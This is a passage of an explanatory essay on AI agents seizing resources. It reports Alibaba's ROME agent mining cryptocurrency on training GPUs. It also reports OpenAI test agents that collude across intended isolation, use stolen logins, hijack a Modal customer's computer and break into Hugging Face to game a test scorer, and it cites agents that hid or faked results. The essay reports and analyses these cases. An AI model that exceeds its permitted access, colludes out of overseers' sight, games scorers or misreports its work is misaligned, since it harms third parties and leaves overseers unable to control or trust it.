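ROME, an agent at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, was being trained for longer tasks of this kind when it began using computers in ways nobody had asked for. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, describes the episode in a short passage on safety. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms about traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations.

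The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the alarms kept returning at times when the agent was running programs, and the team found in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. According to the team, the agent diverted graphics processors from training to mining, and in another case it opened a connection to a computer outside the company. Its tasks neither mentioned nor required either activity.

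This case comes closer than any other evidence so far to an AI agent taking a scarce resource for an open-ended purpose. Processors can't train a model while they are mining cryptocurrency, and money is useful for almost any goal. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning.

That description goes further than the published details. The passage leaves out how many processors the agent diverted, for how long, and who would have received the money, and it includes no quotations from the agent's reasoning. Mining would not have helped the agent pass its programming tests, so reward for success is not an obvious explanation unless the agent had some use for the money. The agent might have copied one of the mining scripts common in public code, or installed a program without knowing that it contained a miner. Logs showing that the agent started the relevant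 steps would be consistent with all of these possibilities. It would help to know whether the agent ever tried to spend or keep what it earned.

Alibaba lost computing time and paid for electricity that it didn't mean to use. The account doesn't mention losses to anyone outside the company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 is far better documented. About 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

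OpenAI had given the agents exercises from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular weakness. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible exercises began looking for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and over the next five days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent" and did not intend to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

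The agents took several things that would be useful for many purposes. They used login details they found exposed on the internet. They took over a computer rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it to reach the rest of the internet. At Hugging Face they got into private databases and code, and by 13 July they had administrator access to OpenAI's internal software store.

METR had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined the attack. Most agents had more than one:

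| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared computers or login details | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators had little time to check this sorting, so the exact numbers may be wrong. But they fit the rest of the records, in which the agents sought access mainly to pass their test. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's computers were running the test programs. It seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, though its record ends soon afterwards.

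So the agents were pursuing an instrumental goal, in Omohundro and Bostrom's sense, in order to succeed in a test. Many joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, hoping to find something they could use, much as Yudkowsky's imperfect maximiser collects energy because spare energy is usually useful. There is little sign of role-play, since agents wrote that OpenAI had not authorised them to touch Hugging Face and then did so anyway.

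The agents also acted largely in error. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they held them back because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so they could have got full marks by cheating without involving Hugging Face. Like an AI that doesn't know its cooling loop would work, they did harm that even their own goals didn't require.

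Some of the agents' behavior is hard to explain as selfishness. Several ran experiments that would probably end their attempts, because the results might help the other agents. One reasoned that its chances were already near zero, so the sacrifice was rational. Such behavior is almost the reverse of the survival instinct that Masumori and Ikegami describe. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to work together in some situations, but METR did not investigate how much that training contributed to this behavior.

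The agents also gave some weight to the harm they might do. One refused to take part in the attack. Another kept using stolen login details but decided not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulation. In the valley's terms, *w* was above zero for these agents but rarely high enough to stop them. Over 90 per cent of the agents that had been exchanging messages for a few hours joined the attack, and one explained: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

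OpenAI chose the period that the investigation covered and could remove confidential details. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR says that the model made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

### Did anyone go without?

The breach at Hugging Face was serious, but the theft of private data was not a resource conflict, because the owners still have their data even though they lost their privacy. The agents' work on the rented computer, by contrast, used capacity that the customer was paying for. METR doesn't report whether the customer's own work suffered, and judging the full extent of the damage was outside its task.

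The clearest interruption happened a week earlier, on 4 July, and involved no theft. So many agents were using OpenAI's internal software store that it stopped working. Their traffic led to a security investigation, and OpenAI paused some of its tests. The incident resembled the case of the twenty data centres in the valley, but on a smaller scale and with engineers affected instead of farmers. The engineers lost a service for a while, but no one lost water, food or a home.

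Other misbehaviour by agents often has nothing to do with resources. The Decoder, a technology news site, mentions a report that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' wishes. Some agents made up results or hid what they had done, which can do harm.

### Newer models

Newer models were not consistently more or less restrained than older ones in these experiments. In Masumori and Ikegami's trials without the "game" sentence, GPT-4o usually attacked its neighbour, and the newer GPT-4.1 never did. As king, however, GPT-4o preserved the pool in every run, and the newer GPT-5 destroyed it in every run. A model's behaviour in one game doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another. The 2026 energy study used the lighter versions of GPT and Gemini, so its results may not hold for the strongest models of that year.

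The agents' ability has changed much more clearly. In GovSim, the researchers had to set aside time for the agents to talk, and most models still couldn't work out how many fish to leave. Two years later, agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart set up their own means of communication, divided the work among hundreds of copies and kept it going for days. Communication helped the GovSim agents preserve a fish stock they all depended on, but in July 2026 it helped the later agents break into a company that their own success did not depend on.
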